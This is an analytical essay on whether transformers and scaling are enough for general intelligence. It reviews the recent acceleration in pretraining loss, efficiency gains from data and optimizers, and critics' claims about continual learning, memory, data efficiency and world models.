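In the METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's published pretraining losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since then, 7.1 times as fast.

The simple scaling law can convert these rates into equivalent increases in compute. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a year at the old rate reduces loss to 0.878, equivalent to using 1.6 times as much compute. A year at the new rate reduces it to 0.744, equivalent to about 45 times as much. If the true exponent for this text were twice as large, a year at the new rate would still be equivalent to nearly 7 times as much compute. Under the law, if compute grows steadily, loss should fall slightly more slowly each year, so a sevenfold acceleration needs another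 explanation, either a sudden jump in compute or better methods.

Pachocki mostly credits long-term research and investment in compute, and automation to a smaller extent, though he adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives a more deflationary account. It argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem in early 2026, applied two years of accumulated human research at once, and used chips that it could have used earlier.

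The longer trend supports gw. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to the model that produced the mathematical results, OpenAI's loss fell from 0.91 to about 0.76. Under the simple law, that drop is equivalent to using 37 times the compute over roughly three and a half years, or 2.8 times a year. Sales of AI chips grew at almost the same rate. A company that improved steadily would have reached about the same loss, so the bend in the curve may reflect when OpenAI's improvements arrived more than how many there were. If so, the loss should soon return to a slower decline, unless AI is now speeding up the research itself.

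Mowshowitz reports that the philosopher Toby Ord raised the possibility that the acceleration is partly an artefact, and that OpenAI concedes its test text is small. With OpenAI's permission, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 Base on the same text with the same tokenizer and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. This makes a pure artefact less likely, because a quirk in how OpenAI's models relate to OpenAI's code would not easily explain a similar score from another company's model.

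### Dividing the gains

None of this shows how much the transformer contributed to the gains, because the leading companies keep their architectures secret. The T in GPT stands for transformer, but the name doesn't reveal the details of the architecture. Pachocki's account of how AI progresses requires only a predictor that improves with scale, and he doesn't specify its layers. Evidence about what produced the gains has to come from smaller or more open projects.

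The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. The target is 3.28, and the starting point was a copy of GPT-2 with 124 million weights. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speedup. METR (2026) classified every record by how original the idea was and where it came from:

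| Origin of the idea | Speedup |
|---|---|
| Taken directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold |
| Adapted from existing work with major changes | 3.0-fold |
| Invented in the speedrun | 1.6-fold |

Most of the gain came from many modest steps. The ideas that METR rated as shallow or moderate produced a 21-fold speedup, while the deep ones produced only about 1.5-fold. One record's 30 percent gain came from switching to a newly released program for computing attention. Early records mostly changed the architecture, while later ones increasingly improved the optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into changes to the weights) and the low-level code.

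The best-known invention of the contest is an optimizer called Muon. Ordinary gradient descent moves a matrix of weights mostly in the few directions where the slope is steepest. Muon rescales the update so that it moves the matrix about equally far in every direction. It was developed on a model with 124 million weights, and it also worked when Moonshot used it to train Kimi K2, which has a trillion. This gain did not come from the architecture, and Muon could train other kinds of networks too.

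A drawback of the speedrun is that it measures time, which faster code can reduce without making the network learn more from each operation. METR cites two estimates of total progress since the original GPT-2 in 2019, 707-fold in training time and about 75-fold in cost. The corresponding estimates of improvement in efficiency per operation are much closer, at 1.6 to 1.7-fold a year.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, separated the effect of the training text from that of the training recipe, which includes the architecture, optimizer, starting weights and learning-rate schedule. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe and a public collection of text, and trained models on combinations of the two. Better text made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. On a logarithmic scale, the text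 accounts for about two thirds of the progress.

The largest of these models used 10¹⁹ operations, a ten-millionth of 10²⁶, so improvements that help only at larger scale would not show up. Still, the result agrees with Yandex's finding that new data helped its model more than new architecture did. It also fits poorly with the Bitter Lesson, because people decide what counts as good text.

Magic reports a much larger gain at a much larger scale. It matched the loss of DeepSeek V4 Pro's base model on private code with about a fiftieth of the compute, for about $0.5 million. It then trained a model with ten times as much compute, which beat every open base model in the comparison. The margin over DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 21-fold on mathematics papers to 127-fold on worked mathematical solutions. For comparison, Moonshot put the gain from Kimi K2 to K3 at 2.5-fold.

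Magic's recipe became about 500 times as efficient as that of its late 2024 model. The team attributes this to tens of changes in architecture, optimizer, training objective and data, whose gains multiplied together. Forty changes that each improved efficiency by 17 percent would produce a gain of that size. To decide whether to keep a change, the team trained three models spanning a hundredfold range of compute and checked whether the fitted curve favoured it at larger scale, much as Kaiser recommends. Many changes that helped tiny models did nothing for big ones, which is a reason not to read too much into the speedrun.

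Magic hasn't published how much each change contributed. It also chose its training text to favour code and AI research over subjects like local news and sport, so some of the advantage on code comes from the training data. Magic hasn't described its layers either, and its team says only that its late-2024 model had an architecture designed for very long contexts. One of the largest published gains in pretraining therefore can't count as evidence for full attention, and might even be evidence against it.

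### Scale alone, or scale with constant improvement

"Transformers plus scale" means using an existing recipe with more compute, weights and text. "Transformers plus continual improvement" means that people, and increasingly AI systems, also keep changing the optimizer, the data, the reinforcement learning, the tools and parts of the network. Defenders of scaling often argue that the first will be enough but cite evidence about the second.

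Suppose OpenAI wants to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.69, in the range where Pachocki expects new abilities. By the simple law, scale alone would require about seven times the compute, which would take two years if compute grows 2.5-fold a year. At the 2026 rate, the same reduction would take about five months.

Scale alone is a poor explanation of recent progress. Most 2026 Claude models used only modestly more compute than GPT-4, o3 beat GPT-4.5 with a worse base model, and Magic caught up with DeepSeek on a fiftieth of the compute. Scale still helps every training method, and the improved methods benefit more from it. But models trained with 2023 methods and more compute would be far behind today's models.

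Continual improvement has much better evidence behind it, but no scaling law guarantees that it will go on. It depends on new ideas, which can get more expensive to find. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR's very uncertain estimate is that people now spend about 16 hours of work, or $2,500, on each further 1 percent of speed in the NanoGPT contest. METR gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run to improve on an already fast record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while two older models made no real progress. Pachocki thinks that newer models could find an avalanche of pretraining improvements as early as 2027, as they did with mathematical results. If he is right, the supply of ideas will stop limiting progress for some time.

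Jones could accept nearly every number in this record. If the gains came from data, optimizers and reinforcement learning, a better architecture might have gained as much from them while starting from a higher base. If some of the gains came from architecture, laboratories may already be moving away from the transformer without announcing it. A laboratory could settle part of this by building a "retro" version of a 2026 model, as Gundlach and colleagues did for earlier transformers. It would restore full softmax attention in every layer, keep everything else the same, and retrain the model at several sizes. No leading laboratory has published such a test.

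## Abilities said to be missing: continual learning, memory, data efficiency and world models

The argument from scaling depends on its fourth premise, that this kind of training can produce every ability general intelligence needs. Critics usually name four abilities they say it fails to produce: learning after release, long-term memory, learning from little data, and an internal model of how the world works.

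Even if a transformer model lacks one of these abilities, the architecture may not be the cause. The cause could instead be training (the objective, the data and the rule that updates the weights) or deployment, meaning how developers run the model after release. One test is whether a different network, trained and released in the same way, would have the same gap. For example, a recurrent network trained on the same text and then frozen would also be unable to change its weights.

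### Learning after release

Continual learning means learning from new experience after release without losing old abilities. Rich Sutton thinks current language models don't do this. "Their weights never change," he says in Sequoia Capital's 2026 interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, and he finds it odd to expect expertise from something that has stopped learning.

Jerry Tworek, who ran OpenAI's reasoning-model team, came to a similar view after first believing that large-scale reinforcement learning was the last missing piece for general intelligence, which in 2024 he thought might arrive in 2025. Sina's *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026) reports that he changed his mind because progress in the laboratory didn't fully turn into reliable work outside it. When a model fails at something new, people collect the failures and retrain it, so in his view the model isn't learning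 on its own.

Developers freeze the weights because training on new data alone can make a model lose what it learned earlier, which is called catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and answers each question by adding the weights that question uses. The old question uses only a, and its answer is 1. The new question uses both, and its answer is 3. The weights start at (1, 0), which gives the right answer to the old question. Gradient descent on the new question alone moves both weights equally, to (2, 1). The model now answers the new question correctly, but its answer to the old question has changed from 1 to 2. Weights of (1, 2) would give the right answer to both questions, and training on both together would find them, which is why laboratories mix old data with new.

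Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable". His main remedy is to give every weight its own learning rate and to learn those rates too. In the example, a very low rate for the weight *a* would lead to roughly (1, 2) and preserve the old answer. Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to develop such methods, but have not yet demonstrated them in a large language model. Javed says the methods would work for language models, but only if developers used them to train a new model from scratch.

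That remedy changes the update rule but not the layers. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Sutton in September 2025, summed up Sutton's position as needing "some new architecture", but in the interview, *Richard Sutton*, Sutton mostly criticizes how the models learn. He objects that they have no goal and no way to find out whether what they said was right, and that gradient descent does nothing to make a network generalize well. These objections would apply equally to a state-space model trained on the same text.

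A limited form of continual learning is already in use. The programming company Cursor updates its autocomplete model with data from many users at once, which reduces the damage any single example can do. Javed objects that this doesn't help someone who wants to teach the model something specific to their own work.

### Networks that stop being able to learn

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose the ability to learn new ones, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024), Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia, Sutton and colleagues trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of photograph apart. With good settings, the networks reached 88 percent accuracy on the early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did about as well as a linear network, or worse.

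In another test, a simulated ant learned to walk on a floor whose friction changed every 2 million steps. The standard reinforcement-learning method got worse after each change. Even with constant friction, the ant improved for about 3 million steps, then its performance collapsed, and after 20 million steps it failed every time. Most of the network's units had become inactive, much like the ReLU unit with a negative weight that gradient descent can't move.

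The researchers fixed this with continual backpropagation, which is ordinary backpropagation except that it regularly gives a tiny share of little-used units new random weights. Networks trained this way kept learning for as long as the tests ran. Since such a small change was enough, the researchers concluded that the problem isn't inherent in neural networks, though they didn't test any transformers.

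In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers with 5 to 314 million weights on eight languages in turn, 5 billion tokens at a time, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, a new language, and measured how quickly its loss fell. Every model eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese, but the larger ones improved more first and began to slow later. Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when trained on a constant mixture of the eight languages, so sudden changes of task aren't the only cause.

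They fitted the onset to a power law:

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

P is the number of weights, excluding the table of token vectors, and T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks before the decline begins. Doubling P delays the decline by only about 77 percent, so they conclude that scale can't prevent it.

In practice the decline may start too late to matter. By this law, a model with a billion weights would start to decline after 1.8 trillion tokens, which an agent reading a million tokens a day would take almost 5,000 years to reach. At 100 billion weights, the decline would start after about 81 trillion tokens, or roughly 800 per weight, whereas Moonshot trained Kimi Linear on about 30 per weight. These figures extrapolate the law far beyond the sizes tested, and the ant example shows that reinforcement learning on a narrow stream of experience can do damage much sooner. For an agent learning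 an ordinary job, though, forgetting looks like a bigger problem than this decline.

The abrupt changes in many of these experiments may also exaggerate the loss of plasticity. Across four benchmarks, *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) found that networks keep their ability to learn for longer when tasks change gradually, as they do in most real work.

### Nested learning

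Google researchers have tried to build continual learning into the network itself. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares a released language model to a person with anterograde amnesia, who remembers life before the illness but can't form new long-term memories. The model can use what it learned in training and what is in its context, but nothing in its context is added to what it learned in training.

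"Nested Learning" describes a transformer as having memory that updates at two extreme speeds. The context available to attention changes with every token, while the feed-forward weights never change after training. The paper's continuum memory system replaces each feed-forward network with a chain of networks that update at different intervals, some every few hundred tokens and others every few thousand. The faster networks adapt quickly but soon forget, and the model can partly recover what they lose from the slower ones, which change less and retain more.

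The researchers tested the idea on Meta's Llama 3, a pretrained transformer. The model read material on two languages it hardly knew, Kalamang and Manchu, and then translated phrases from both into English. An ordinary Llama did well when it studied one language, but its scores dropped sharply when it studied the two one after the other. With three extra levels of memory, the model nearly regained its single-language scores.

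They also trained new models from scratch. One, called Hope, replaces attention with a recurrent memory that modifies its own update rule. Hope-Attention keeps softmax attention and changes only the feed-forward part. These are percentages of correct answers when the models had to find items hidden in 16,000 tokens of text:

| Item to find | Transformer | Hope-Attention | Hope |
|---|---|---|---|
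| A pass key | 79.8 | 100 | 100 |
| A number | 94.2 | 94.4 | 78.2 |
| A long random identifier | 40.8 | 42.4 | 24.8 |
| One of several similar keys | 61.4 | 60.8 | 14.8 |

Hope did better than the transformer on general language tests, averaging 58.0 to 53.4 with 1.3 billion weights. That gap is somewhat larger than the swings of 2 to 4 points that Allen-Zhu attributes to luck at that size. But the best model for looking things up was Hope-Attention, which keeps attention and changes the other half of the network. This report still counts it as a transformer.

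Nobody has published a test of nested learning at the size of a commercial model, and the experiments use single long texts or short series of tasks, not months of work. genfutures' *The Post-Transformer Era* points to the harder problem of how the model should decide what to store in long-term memory.

### Long contexts and written notes

Memory is narrower than continual learning. It is the ability to store particular events and facts and retrieve them later, whether or not they make the model more skilled. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, counts it among the missing pieces. In Sina's *让AI像爱因斯坦？* (2026), he says that long contexts won't solve long-term intelligence, and that agents also need memory, consolidation and a way to avoid forgetting.

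The usual reply is that a model can keep its experience in its context, or write notes to a file and read them later. Whether this is enough depends on how much there is to remember. Suppose a new employee hears and reads 50,000 words each working day. Over six months that comes to about 6 million words, or 8 million tokens. A context of a million tokens would be full after about three weeks, but notes a tenth as long as the original text would fit all six months.

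Notes work well for keeping facts, such as which client dislikes phone calls, but less well for keeping skills. Javed gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but over two or three years many learn to do it by watching their feet, and no written instructions could replace that practice. Much of the judgement people acquire at work may also have to be learned through practice, though nobody knows how much.

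GPT-6 Astra did far worse on ARC-AGI-3 with only its visible notes than when the system also preserved its hidden reasoning state, which suggests that notes lose some useful information. The games are short compared with a job, so the loss could be greater over months. But neither setup changed the model's weights, and the better one only saved more of what the model had already computed.

Tworek accepts that learning in context is flexible and avoids catastrophic forgetting. He objects that it doesn't last, because programming tools have to compress the context after a while, and a model that remembers only the last few dozen minutes hasn't learned in any long-term sense. Longer contexts and better notes reduce this problem but don't solve it. The architecture matters because sparse and linear attention determine how much context a developer can afford, but deciding what to save and when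 to reload it is part of deployment.

A direct test would be to give an agent the same job for six months, with notes but frozen weights, and measure whether it did better in the last month than in the first. If it improved about as much as a new employee would, frozen weights would be a minor limitation. If it stopped improving after a few weeks, developers would need to update the weights, and the evidence from nested learning suggests that they could do so inside a transformer.

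### Learning from less data

Data efficiency is how much a system learns from a given amount of data. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, considers the gap between models and people fundamental. "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," he says in Patel's *Ilya Sutskever*, an interview from November 2025. He says a fifteen-year-old has seen a tiny fraction of a model's training data and knows much less, but knows it more deeply and doesn't make the mistakes that models make.

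A child who takes in 20,000 words a day reaches about 110 million words, or 150 million tokens, by the age of 15. DeepSeek V4 Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, about 220,000 times as many.

Counting the other senses narrows the gap. If the nerves from the eyes carry about 2 million bytes a second, a child awake for 12 hours a day takes in about 10¹⁴ bytes by age four, roughly as many as in DeepSeek's training text. But children born blind also learn to talk, from far less data, so sight can't be the main explanation.

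Another reply is that evolution counts as training, so pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood together. Sutskever accepts this for vision, hearing and movement, but not for language, mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for. If people learn those quickly too, he argues, they may simply have a better way of learning.

His argument is weaker than it looks, because people may do mathematics with older abilities that evolution did shape, such as a sense of space and quantity. But the evolutionary reply also has a problem, because the human genome is too small to hold anything like the contents of a training corpus. It has about 3 billion letters of 2 bits each, or around 750 million bytes, while Kimi K3's weights take up more than a thousand times as much even in a very compact format. Evolution could instead have handed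 down a wiring plan, a learning rule and a tendency to pay attention to the right things, such as faces. If these make children efficient, then calling evolution "training" doesn't remove the gap, because AI researchers still have to design them.

Driving is the critics' favourite example. In *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, a writer for the news site Transformer recalls needing 50 hours of supervised practice before she could apply for a licence in Florida. Waymo's cars have covered more than 200 million miles, which at 25 miles an hour is 160,000 times as many hours. The comparison is unfair to Waymo, since most of those miles were paid journeys and a driverless taxi has to be much safer than a teenage driver, but it would still be hard to get the ratio anywhere near one.

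Architecture can affect data efficiency, as when convolutional networks beat the first vision transformers on small image datasets. Better training text has also improved it greatly. Sutskever attributes the problem to "some machine learning principle" that he declines to describe, and he allows that brain cells may do more computation than people think, so he hasn't blamed attention.

Data inefficiency matters mainly when data are scarce. There is so much text on history and programming that an inefficient learner can still learn those subjects well. But the habits of a small company are known only to the people who work there, and a learner that needs thousands of examples of each habit will never get that many. In-context learning needs far less data, since a model can pick up a new format from two or three examples, but the model loses what it learned once the context is gone. Poor data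 efficiency is therefore a problem for transformers mainly in the same cases as the lack of continual learning.

### World models and JEPA

A world model is an internal model of how things change, which lets a system predict the results of an action before taking it. Yann LeCun, who left his job as Meta's chief AI scientist in 2025 and started AMI Labs, thinks LLMs lack such a model and says that "we are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs". Sutton agrees, and told Patel that LLMs can predict what a person would say but not what will happen.

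LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), predicts a compressed description of the data instead of the data itself. Suppose a video shows a ball rolling past a tree with 1,000 leaves, and each frame consists of 1,001 numbers, one for the position of the ball and one for each leaf. The ball moves predictably, but each leaf flutters at random, so even the best prediction of a leaf has an average squared error of 1. A model that predicts all the numbers and gets the ball wrong by 3 has a loss of 9 + 1,000 = 1,009. Learning the ball's motion perfectly lowers the loss to 1,000, an improvement of less than 1 percent, so training puts little emphasis on the ball.

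JEPA has two parts, an encoder E, which turns a frame into a short vector, and a predictor P, which guesses the next frame's vector from the current one. For a current frame x and a next frame y, the loss is

‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

If the encoder keeps the ball and drops the leaves, this loss is 9 before the predictor learns the motion and 0 afterwards, so training goes entirely into predicting the ball. But an encoder that outputs the same vector for every frame also has a loss of 0, even though it has learned nothing. Designers prevent this, for example by penalizing vectors that hardly vary, or by computing the target E(y) with a slowly changing copy of the encoder that gradient descent doesn't adjust directly.

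The formula leaves open what kind of layers E and P have. Despite its name, JEPA is mainly a training objective, and Meta's own versions for images and video use transformers for both parts. In one experiment, a robot controlled by V-JEPA 2, one of these models, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before. *Transformer* notes that planning of this kind is still limited to fairly short, specific tasks. If LeCun is right, the result will probably be a transformer trained with a new objective.

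The case for JEPA is also weaker for text than for video. When people write, they leave out most unpredictable detail, such as how leaves flutter, so predicting the next token wastes less effort on noise.

It is less clear that language models lack a world model. Patel told Sutton that predicting trillions of tokens of human writing must require one. Sutton replied that copying people who have a model of the world is different from having one. He made an exception for mathematics, where the rules are known and the work is closer to computation. The proofs of 2026 therefore don't refute him.

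ARC-AGI-3 is a better test of his claim, because the player must find out what each action does and then plan with that knowledge. GPT-6 Astra did this almost perfectly. Sutton told Sequoia Capital that no system in his field learns a model and then plans with it. That was too strong even before Astra, since DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of Atari games in 2019 and used it to search for good moves. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does this with abstractions it discovered for itself, is harder to refute.

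If general intelligence means skilled intellectual work, a model of how clients, budgets and programs react matters more than a model of how balls roll. Critics haven't shown that training on text and on the results of an agent's own actions can't produce such a model. If it can't, the remedy would be different data or a different objective.

### What the sceptics expect

Several of the best-known doubters want to add to transformers rather than abandon them. Hassabis expects to need "one or two more breakthroughs", such as continual learning and better memory, but Manifold's *Are Transformers “the last technology to do all of ML” (before AGI)?* records that he rejects the idea that language models are a dead end and expects large foundation models to be a key part of the final system. John D. Cook's *AGI, ASI, A*I* quotes him as saying that half of DeepMind's effort goes into scaling and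 half into innovation, and that he bets on needing both. Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically* reports that he now expects AGI, by which he means the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years, after saying three to five earlier in 2026.

Of these critics, Tworek and Rohan Anil, his co-founder at Core Automation, come closest to blaming the architecture itself. Tworek thinks transformers are "pretty clearly not" the last technology machine learning will need, and he wants the ability to learn built into the architecture. But according to Sina's report on the company, the next design needn't give up the transformer completely. Anil also objects to the fixed number of layers, which limits how much a transformer can compute in one pass, though chain of thought gets around that limit.

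The best-known survey asked a broader question, whether scaling up current approaches would produce general intelligence. It was part of a March 2025 report on the future of AI research from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025), which also drew on the work of 24 experts. Of the 475 people surveyed, 76 percent thought this outcome "unlikely" or "very unlikely" (van der Weij, *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). According to The Decoder, 67 percent of the respondents worked in academia and 53 percent were in North America. Only 19 percent worked for companies, which by then were training nearly all the largest models.

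The question was about "current AI approaches", not transformers, so someone who expects a transformer with continual learning to succeed could have answered "very unlikely". It was also about scaling alone, which has since proved to be a small part of how models improve. The answers predate the models of late 2025 and 2026, so they are poor evidence of what the same people would say now. In a very small Manifold market with more specific options, traders gave 50 percent to breakthroughs that build on transformers, 38 percent to a completely different paradigm, and 7 percent to transformers simply scaling best.

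Some sceptical predictions now look wrong. A model that writes one token after another can still draft a plan in its chain of thought, check it and start again, so LeCun's argument that writing this way prevents planning never quite followed. In 2026 such models proved theorems and completed software tasks that take a person two working days. The AAAI panel also listed long-term planning among the weaknesses of current systems, but it began its work in 2024, when the best models could only manage tasks that take a person well under an hour.

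Confident predictions on the other side have failed too, including Tworek's claim that general intelligence might arrive in 2025. The panel also said that AI systems couldn't learn continuously, which is still true of nearly every model available in December 2026.
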